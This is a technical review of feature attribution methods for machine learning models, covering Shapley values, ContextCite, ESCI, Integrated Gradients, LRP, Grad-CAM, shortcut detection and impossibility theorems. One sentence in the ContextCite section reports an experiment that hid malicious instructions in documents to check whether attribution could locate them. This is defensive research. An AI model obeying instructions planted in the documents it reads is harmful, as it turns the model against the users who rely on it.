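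Their case for conditional removal comes from biology. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes, and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Conditional removal ranked more of the 40 genes near the top because it gave credit to relevant genes that the model had left out. That is useful to a biologist who is looking for genes to test and doesn't care about the particular model. Conditional removal can also help an auditor check whether a model uses other features as a proxy for a sensitive one that its developers excluded.

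Researchers still disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional Shapley values. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional values, warns that marginal values are misleading when features are highly dependent. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that marginal removal puts too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the statistics of the data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, although KernelSHAP uses marginal removal by default.

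Marginal removal is the better default for explaining what a bank's model did with an application, because it never credits a feature that the model ignores. When features are strongly correlated, computing both versions is worthwhile. If the results differ a lot, the analyst should check how much the marginal result depends on applicants who could not exist.

### Removing sentences from a prompt

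Language models accept text of varying length, so an investigator can delete a sentence without choosing a replacement. The remaining text may still be odd, for instance if a pronoun no longer has the noun it referred to. A model may word its answer differently every time, so researchers usually take the probability of the original answer as the output to explain, and measure it again after each deletion. That probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is tiny for a long answer, so researchers use its logarithm. If deleting a sentence lowers the answer's probability from 80% to 20%, the log-probability falls by about 1.4.

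*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to find which sentences in a document led a model to its answer. The method resembles LIME without the distance weights. It keeps or deletes each sentence at random, measures the probability p of the original answer, and fits a linear formula to ln(p / (1 − p)), which is almost the same as the log-probability when p is small. The fitting procedure, Lasso, pushes most coefficients to zero. This lets ContextCite work with few samples, because an answer usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough for a document of 98 sentences, while occlusion would have needed 98 deletions, one for each sentence.

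To explain a single statement within an answer, ContextCite uses the probability of that statement given everything before it. The resulting scores measure how much each part of the context influenced the statement, not whether it supports the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, ContextCite should point to the misread sentence, while a conventional citation tool might find nothing that supports the claim.

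Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. With only 32 samples, ContextCite consistently matched or beat occlusion, gradients, text similarity and attention weights (the numbers that set how much a model draws on each earlier token). Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama but did badly on Phi-3. In another test, the researchers hid malicious instructions in the documents, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

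These tests measure the effects of deletion, which ContextCite is also fitted to predict, so they show that it predicts those effects well but not how the model used a sentence. A linear formula can also miss interactions, such as when an answer needs two facts together.

Occlusion takes a lot of computation on long documents. *AttriBoT* (2024) presents several ways to speed it up, including using a smaller model in place of the one under study. Smaller substitutes produce attributions that are less faithful to the original model.

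All these methods need the probability of a chosen answer, which many commercial models don't provide. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) introduces ESCI, a method for models that return only text. ESCI collects responses from the model and trains a separate network to score how well a prompt and a response fit together. That network then guides the training of an interpreter, which picks out the prompt sentences that best account for a chosen sentence of the response.

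Training ESCI's interpreter takes 20,000 queries, and it needs none afterwards. A version of LIME adapted to text-only access took 1,000 queries for each prompt, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total when explaining more than 20 prompts.

In a test of ESCI, Llama-3.1-8B wrote short biographies from lists of facts. It was then run again, once with only the selected sentences and once with only the others. Another model scored from 0 to 1 how well each new text supported the original statement. The gap between the two scores shows how much better the selected sentences preserved the statement.

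| How the sentences were selected | Selected sentences only | Other sentences only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, text-only version | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.131 |
| ESCI | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.108 |
| Asking Llama itself | 0.523 | 0.457 | 0.066 |
| At random | 0.408 | 0.652 | −0.244 |

ESCI did nearly as well as LIME here and better than asking the model to explain itself, but this result depends on the choice of test. When the researchers instead used the log-probability of the original statement, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ESCI's gap was 0.124 and LIME's was 0.421. Matching words between the facts and the statement did better still, at 0.725. Rezaee and colleagues think shared wording explains this, and they prefer the test based on meaning.

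ESCI also differs from the other methods by removing nothing when it explains a new prompt. It relies on patterns learned from earlier prompts and responses. Rezaee and colleagues describe its attributions as observational, not causal. An auditor could use it to screen many responses with little computation, then delete the highlighted sentences from the most important prompts and query the model again.

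## Attribution by gradients: saliency maps, Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

Scoring features by removing them takes many queries, but an investigator with access to gradients can score every feature in a single backward pass. However, a gradient describes how the model's score responds to a very small change in a feature, while people usually want to know how much the feature contributed to the whole score. Researchers have tried several ways to estimate this contribution from gradients, and most of their methods fix a weakness in an earlier one.

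### Raw gradients and saliency maps

For the refused applicant, the gradient of the bank's score is (4, 1, 1). The slope for tenure is the same for every applicant, but the slopes for income (2 + 4 × savings) and savings (4 × income) vary between applicants.

Raising the applicant's income by 0.01 would add 0.04 to the score, as the gradient predicts. The prediction is less accurate when several features change together. If income and savings both rose by 0.1, the gradient would predict an increase of 0.5, but the score would rise by 0.54 because the two features interact.

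Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied this idea to photographs in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. For tiny changes to one photograph, a neural network behaves almost like a linear model, with the gradient as the weights. Each pixel has three gradient values, one per colour, and the researchers kept the largest absolute value. The resulting heat map, called a saliency map, shows which pixels would affect the class score most if changed slightly.

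They expected these pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to locate objects in a public competition. Their network, trained only on labels and not on object locations, failed on 46.4% of the test images, even with five guesses for each. The winning system, which was trained on object locations, failed on 29.9%. The maps therefore contained real but rough information about location.

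### SmoothGrad

Raw saliency maps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered across the picture. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) considered whether this was because the network really depends on those pixels or because the slopes fluctuate so sharply that their values at any one point mean little. To investigate, they moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy that people could not tell apart from it. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel changed a great deal.

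Their remedy is to add random noise to the photograph many times and average the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ gradient at (x + noise)

They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel-value range worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Smoothing would leave the loan applicant's gradient at (4, 1, 1), because the slopes in the bank's formula change steadily and the noise averages out.

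Smilkov and colleagues looked at 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than raw gradient maps. They acknowledged that the correct maps were unknown, so this is evidence that SmoothGrad's maps are plausible, not that they are faithful to the network. If a network depended on scattered pixels, a smoother map could hide that.

The noise can also create impossible inputs. The applicant's tenure is already at its maximum of 1, so about half the noisy copies would exceed it. *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds the same problem with pixel values, and puts the proportion of extra noise from out-of-range copies at up to 12.6%.

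### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Averaging nearby slopes doesn't help if they are all zero. For example, the function f(x) = min(x, 1) rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat, which is called saturation. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient gives x no importance, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

The bank's probability of repayment has a milder form of the same problem. Its slope is about 0.24 at the refused applicant's score of 2.0, but only about 0.03 at a score of 6. The gradient therefore shrinks most for the applicants the bank is surest about, even though their features produced the high probability.

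Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients to solve this. The method moves in a straight line from a reference x′ to the case x and averages the slopes along the way. It then multiplies each feature's average slope by how far that feature moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the case. If F(x) = min(x, 1) and x moves from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

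In the loan example, the baseline is an applicant with zero for every feature. As savings rise from 0 to 0.5, the slope for income rises steadily from 2 to 4. It averages 3, so income's attribution is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The slope for tenure stays at 1, so tenure's attribution is 1 × 1 = 1.0. The slope for savings rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, so savings' attribution is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| Method | Income | Tenure | Savings | Total |
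|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 1 | 1 | Slopes, so the total has no meaning |
| Gradient × Input | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Integrated Gradients from the average applicant | −1.0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Gradient × Input counts the interaction twice, as occlusion does. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives exactly the Shapley values. Shapley's method averages income's slope when income is added before savings (2) and after savings (4), which gives 3. Integrated Gradients also averages all the slopes in between, but because they rise evenly from 2 to 4, the average is the same.

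The two methods can disagree on other formulas. If the interaction were income × savings², Integrated Gradients from zero would give savings two thirds of the effect, while Shapley values would give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with values of 1 and 3 and a reference of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller all along the path from the reference and so determines the output. Shapley values give each feature half, because the output stays at zero until both are present. The researchers call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

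They justify their method with axioms, several of which it shares with Shapley values, including completeness. Two others are important for comparing gradient methods:

- **Sensitivity**: if the case and the reference differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Raw gradients fail this on min(x, 1).
- **Implementation invariance**: two models that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however they compute it.

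A curved path from the reference to the case would also meet these requirements. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness. It proves uniqueness under four corrected sets of axioms, but these do not determine which reference to use.

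Integrated Gradients also needs much less computation than sampling Shapley values for large inputs. Adding the pixels of a 100 × 100 image one at a time, in a single order, takes 10,000 runs of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 gradient calculations to get within 5% of the exact answer, though a translation system took 100 to 1,000. Analysts can check the accuracy by comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline.

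### References that hide features

Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a feature equal to its reference value always gets an attribution of zero. The applicant's savings equal the average applicant's, so they get zero when the average applicant is the reference, even though more savings would raise the score.

Multiplying the gradient by the image can hide the object that the network recognised. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a network that correctly identifies a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, every pixel of the ball gets a score of zero. Integrated Gradients with a black reference also gives these pixels a score of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues nevertheless recommended a black reference for object recognition because it conveys no signal and makes for cleaner pictures.

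One remedy is to average over many references. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) did this with Expected Gradients in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They compared each chest X-ray with X-rays of patients without COVID-19, so a dark pixel could still get a score if it was lighter in other patients. Using X-rays from another dataset as references produced similar maps. But contributions can still cancel out. If the bank compared the applicant with its whole population, savings would again get zero, because comparisons with people who have less would offset comparisons with people who have more.

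### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took another route around saturation. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. At each step, a unit divides its share among the units that fed into it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, give the rule as

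Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the later layer, and zᵢⱼ is what unit i in the earlier layer contributed to unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 2 and received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 1.5 and 0.5. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' scores add up to the output.

LRP can give different explanations of two networks that behave identically. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks that both subtract the second input and 1 from the first input, and output zero if the result is negative. One network subtracts the 1 at the end and the other subtracts it at the start. With inputs of 3 and 1, both output 1. In the first network, the last unit receives contributions of 3 and −1 from the inputs, so LRP gives them 1.5 and −0.5. In the second, the contributions are 2 and −1, and LRP gives the inputs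 those same values. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

The researchers consider this a flaw because training might produce either network by chance. This objection is strong when the explanation is for a loan applicant, who is affected only by the model's output, but weaker when an engineer wants to know how a particular network computed its answer, because the two networks compute it differently.

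LRP can also have the problem with black pixels. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Sarpong and Commey note that in ReLU networks without added constants, a common version of LRP gives the same result as Gradient × Input.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, need extra rules because their attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, and their normalisation layers rescale the activations. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to a transformer but stopped partway because it aimed to score the attention heads (parallel parts of an attention layer), not the words. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some early versions applied LRP's rules inside the attention blocks but not in the network's other main blocks.

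In 2024 Achtibat and colleagues published AttnLRP, which has rules for attention and normalisation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes how to compute it efficiently by running one backward pass with altered slopes at the difficult layers, then multiplying the result by the input. An explanation therefore takes about as much computation as a single gradient. Researchers are still revising the method. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that versions for transformers were missing the relevance of each word's position, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines where LRP's scores differ from the effect of removing a word.

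### Grad-CAM

Pixel-level maps have another weakness: they can look nearly the same whichever class they are supposed to explain. Grad-CAM avoids this by working near the end of the network, where units respond to larger patterns such as parts of objects. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of activations showing where it responded. The method has three steps:

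1. For each grid Aᵏ in the last convolutional layer, average the slopes of the class score with respect to its activations. The average, αₖ, is the grid's weight.
2. Add up the grids, each multiplied by its weight.
3. Set negative values to zero and stretch the result over the image.

The map is max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ). Setting negative values to zero removes any evidence against the class. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used most, the grid has only 14 × 14 cells, so the map is coarse. To sharpen it, they multiplied it by a pixel-level map from Guided Backpropagation. They showed people maps of photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which kind each map highlighted. People were right 61% of the time with the combined map and 44% with Guided Backpropagation alone, where guessing would give 50%.

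Selvaraju and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 images. The rank correlation with occlusion averaged 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than earlier methods, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, so Grad-CAM and occlusion often rank parts of an image quite differently.

Grad-CAM has become popular in medical imaging. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covered 127 studies in 2026 and found that 47 used an explanation method. Of those, 31 used Grad-CAM.

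### What a heat map leaves out

A heat map shows where the score is sensitive, or where a method has assigned credit, but not what the model detected there or how it combined the parts. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM can locate a cat without making clear why the network called it a tiger cat, because the map is too coarse to separate the stripes from the ears.

The loan shows what gets lost when parts combine. Imagine that the bank used this formula, which has no interaction:

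score = 3 × income + tenure + 0.5 × savings

Under this formula, the refused applicant would still score 2.0, and Integrated Gradients from zero would still give 0.75, 1.0 and 0.25. But raising savings to 1 would bring the score only to 2.25, whereas under the real formula it would reach 2.5, enough for the loan. The attributions are correct for both formulas, so the applicant can't tell from them which one is real. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions or the network's logic.

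A heat map may also not show how strongly the network predicted a class. Selvaraju and colleagues made tiny changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. Grad-CAM's maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals, although the network now gave both classes a probability near zero. The researchers present this as robustness, but anyone who saw only those maps might think the network had recognised the animals.

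### Source tags, padding and hospital markers

Heat maps have been most useful for finding models that get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied two image classifiers, a neural network and an older type based on Fisher vectors, on the 9,963 photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007. Both recognised horses accurately. LRP's maps for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, but many of those for the Fisher vector model highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

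The researchers then tested what the maps suggested. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" score and hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the maps because they show how the tag affects the output.

The neural network relied on a different shortcut, which the researchers missed when they checked heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognise them. The researchers noticed this only after a program grouped the heat maps by similarity and showed that the network classified aeroplanes in several distinct ways. Changing the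 padding strongly affected the network's output.

Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a shortcut in a network that sorted photographs into doctors and nurses. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network misclassified female doctors and male nurses. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the numbers of men and women in these pictures, accuracy on a test set rose from 82% to 90%.

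DeGrave and colleagues found more serious shortcuts in networks for detecting COVID-19, which they had built in the same way as several published systems. Their first dataset combined 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one American hospital with 408 positive ones from publications and websites. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the sources.

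To check this, the researchers swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell about 280-fold for the positive X-ray and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

Testing at another hospital would not have revealed every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that the patient's position in the X-ray differed between positive and negative cases in both datasets, so a network could use it and still do well elsewhere. A later paper, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), used networks that each search for one kind of shortcut. These networks could tell positive from negative cases in COVIDx, a widely available X-ray dataset, by sharpness and by contrast. Both are properties of the whole image, so they would be hard to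 see in a heat map, where no one region would stand out. The same networks found neither shortcut in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, measured how closely heat maps match what doctors consider important. Two radiologists outlined 10 kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how well people agree with one another. The researchers turned the heat maps from seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion, into outlines. They then compared these outlines and the second group's with those of the first two radiologists.

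Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap with the first outlines was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's in the preprint and 24.0% worse in the published version. On an easier test, based only on whether the brightest point of the map falls inside the outline, Grad-CAM was 29.4% worse in the preprint. The results varied greatly between findings. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1% better for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. It did worst on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places.

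These results are hard to interpret. For medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the network gave a random X-ray with a device a higher score than one without it about 97% of the time, yet the brightest point of the map fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Either the network was using something else that tends to accompany devices, or Grad-CAM put the evidence in the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know which. A map that matches a radiologist's outline is plausible, but showing that it is faithful takes a different test, such as editing the image or randomising the network's weights to see whether the map changes.

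Some recent results are much better. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reported in 2026 that the brightest point of Grad-CAM's maps fell on the tumour in 91% of 912 scans. Locating a lung tumour on CT is a different task from finding 10 kinds of abnormality on X-rays, so this result doesn't show that Grad-CAM itself has improved. In another 2026 study, *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps for chest X-rays that the network had classified correctly. They judged that 95 matched the expected abnormality at least partly, but 9 visibly highlighted an artefact.

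## What feature attributions provably cannot tell you

Analysts can fix an attribution that used too few samples or a badly chosen reference. Other failures remain even when a method computes its scores exactly, and since 2022 researchers have proved several theorems about them. How much each theorem matters for a real decision depends on its assumptions about the model, the method or the question.

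### One feature, two opposite slopes

Consider two models that each have a single feature x:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

With a reference of 0 and a case of 1, both outputs rise from 0 to 1. Each model has only one feature, so any method that satisfies completeness must give it an attribution of 1 in both. But at the case, the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1. Raising x to 1.1 would increase f to 1.1 and reduce g to 0.88. Someone who saw only the attribution couldn't tell whether to raise or lower x to increase the output.

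Models can also behave identically near the case but get different attributions. Suppose a third model outputs x when x is above 0.5, and 0.5 otherwise. Near 1 it matches f exactly, but its attribution is 0.5 because its output at the reference differs from f's.

### Complete and linear methods

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the same problem affects every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model only adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it. SHAP with marginal removal and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

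The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case, and that at least part of the reference lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in whatever way the user is asking about near the case and are piecewise linear further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

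The proof is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose we want a model that rises near the case and has an attribution of 1. We draw the rising part first, then bend the line farther from the case until the average output over the reference is 1 below the output for the case, as completeness requires. The same method works for a model that falls or stays flat near the case, and for any attribution. The attribution therefore doesn't rule out any local behaviour.

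Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that uses the attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Sensitivity is how reliably the test detects one behaviour, and specificity is how reliably it recognises the other, both in the worst case over all models in the class. For any such test,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than tossing a coin. This applies to finding recourse (a change that would get someone a better decision) and to checking whether a model uses a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A plain gradient has no such problem if the changes are small enough, because it doesn't depend on a distant reference.

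The researchers also tested trained neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. To find the right answers, they moved each feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, but the image tests treated each pixel as a feature. Changing one pixel usually has little effect, so these tests are weak evidence about methods that score whole regions.

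Questions that these methods cannot answer are often easy to answer by changing the feature and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that repeated queries can detect a spurious feature as reliably as the user wants, if the user knows a limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, the output changes no faster than the inputs, and the user wants to know whether changing 10 watermark pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries required grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

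### Whether an explanation narrows down the model

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked more generally how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with a class of possible models, such as all decision trees. The prediction for one case rules out every model that predicts something else, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if the models that remain after both form a less complex class than those that remain after the prediction alone.

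They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best-fitting model in a class can match random labels σᵢ of +1 or −1 on n random inputs:

complexity = average of [ max over models g of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

If the models consistent with an explanation can fit random labels as well as the full set of models could, the explanation has not narrowed down what the model might do on other inputs.

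If a model is linear, its gradient and one output determine the whole model. But a model might also contain a tiny ripple such as 0.001 × sin(10,000x), which changes the output by at most 0.001 but the slope by as much as 10. When ripples like this are possible, you cannot infer the model's behaviour elsewhere from its slope at one point.

Günther and colleagues proved similar results for other methods, including anchors. An anchor is a rule about feature values, together with the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision.

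| Explanation | Not informative about | Informative about |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions in general | Functions whose slopes are limited in size and change slowly |
| SHAP with marginal removal | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Even trees of any depth |
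| Some counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous functions in general | Trees of limited depth |
| The nearest possible counterfactual | | Even trees of any depth and continuous functions in general |

SHAP's scores for a case depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the case. A deep enough tree can fit almost any set of other inputs without changing either, so the result holds for SHAP even though SHAP uses outputs from a large part of the input space.

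An explanation can become informative if it comes with a guarantee about a whole region. The nearest possible counterfactual provides one, because every input closer to the case must get the same decision. Software usually searches for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. A developer could also guarantee that the gradient changes slowly within a stated distance of the case. That guarantee makes the gradient informative for models whose slopes are limited in size but could otherwise change quickly.

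Günther and colleagues conclude that current methods are unsuitable for audits and high-risk uses unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. This conclusion is too strong for some purposes. If the bank's model could be any deep tree, telling the refused applicant that an income of 0.375 would have been enough is not informative by their definition, because it reveals only one more decision, but it may be what the applicant wants to know. An explanation that is informative by this definition might also rule out very little, since the definition requires only some reduction in complexity.

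### Irrelevant features with high scores

Exact Shapley values can also mislead for a very small model. In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang describe a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model uses three features: whether the student is an honours student, whether their home is urban, and whether they study humanities, arts or sciences. It predicts 1 activity for every honours student. For other students it predicts 0, except for arts students, for whom it predicts 4 if their home is non-urban and 7 if it is urban.

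The case to explain is an honours student in the sciences from an urban home. Being an honours student guarantees the prediction of 1, whatever the other features are. Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Only honours status is relevant here. But if every combination of features is equally likely, it gets a Shapley value of zero:

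| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value | Shapley value if the arts predictions were 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours status | Yes | 0 | 0.28 |
| Home | No | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Field of study | No | −0.50 | −0.22 |

Learning first that the student is an honours student lowers the expected prediction from the average of 1.42 to 1. Learning it after the field of study raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1. These increases and decreases cancel out over all the possible orders. Changing the predictions for arts students who are not in the honours programme moves honours status to the top of the ranking, although the predictions for honours students stay the same. Marginal and conditional removal give the same values because the features are independent.

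Bilodeau and colleagues quote researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. This doesn't follow, because a feature can determine the output and still score zero, as the honours example shows.

The problem also occurs in continuous models. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes one with two features, in which the first feature's value alone determines the output in the case being explained. Yet that feature has a Shapley value of 0, while the other has 0.5.

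In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, the same researchers (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) had earlier argued that the problem is what people put into Shapley's formula, not the formula itself. They propose replacing the expected output with 1 if the known features guarantee the decision and 0 if they don't. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the college example, honours status would score 1 and the other features 0.

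These scores are hard to compute, even for some kinds of classifier whose ordinary Shapley values are quick to calculate. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that any score with this property must also be hard to compute, because just deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard for very simple kinds of classifier. No known algorithm can decide this quickly in every case.

A program called nuSHAP avoids the difficulty by checking the guarantees only on a sample of inputs. Létoffé and colleagues compared its top five features with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings. The average score for each dataset ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for irises. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the irises. The disagreement also doesn't show which ranking is more useful, since the two programs measure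 different things.

### Useful advice and stable advice

People who want to change a decision may want an explanation that points to a change they can make. They may also want it to be robust, so that nearly identical people get nearly identical advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no attribution method can always do both. For almost any way of measuring how much a person benefits from the model's outputs, there is a continuous model on which every attribution method either fails to give useful advice for some people or changes its advice abruptly.

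A score of x² illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose someone wants to raise their score by 1 and can change x by at most 2. If x is above 0.75, only increasing it works, so the attribution must be positive. If x is below −0.75, only decreasing it works, so the attribution must be negative. An attribution that changes smoothly must pass through zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though the person could succeed by moving either way.

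In this example, SmoothGrad gives an attribution of 2x, which varies continuously with x but is zero at x = 0, so a person there gets no advice. Counterfactuals always provide a change if one is possible, but two people on either side of zero can get opposite advice. Fokkema and colleagues think useful advice should take priority, which seems right for someone refused a loan.

They suggest giving people several options instead of one, which would make abrupt changes easier to avoid. Both properties can also hold when the approved cases form a convex region, meaning that every point on the straight line between two approved cases is also approved. There is then only one nearest approved case, and it changes smoothly as the applicant's features change. Even the bank's short formula doesn't meet this condition, because income and savings interact.

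### How far the theorems reach

The objection that these results describe worst cases has some force against the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which requires a test to work for every model in a class, but they also proved a result about averages. It covers models of the form ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the reference values average 0 and their squares average between 0.5 and 1, a complete method gives an attribution with the wrong sign for a quarter to a half of these models. Their experiments on trained networks also suggest that the problem is common.

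The same reply fails against Günther and colleagues, because their negative results hold for every model in the class, not just unusual ones. Fokkema and colleagues prove only that a problematic model exists, but their example is as simple as x². The points where advice must jump may be rare, but everyone near such a point could get very different advice after a small change. As for the college example, Marques-Silva and Huang checked every function of four yes-or-no features and found that three of the defects they define each occur in more than 55% of these functions. But most of these functions look nothing like a trained model, so the figure doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people in practice.

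Another reply is that trained models may be simpler than the theorems allow. Günther and colleagues' results support this, since explanations become informative once the class of models is simple enough. Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest that gradients may have done better on tabular data because the models were simpler. But someone has to establish that the model is simple, and an outsider who can make only a few queries cannot assume it.

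SHAP can mislead even when the model is simple. The college example is a shallow tree with three features, and SHAP is informative about shallow trees in Günther and colleagues' sense, but it gives the deciding feature a score of zero. Simple models can also rank the same features differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of strongly correlated features can be both faithful and stable. The proof requires only the Rashomon effect, in which two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders. A single fixed ranking must then be wrong about one of the models.

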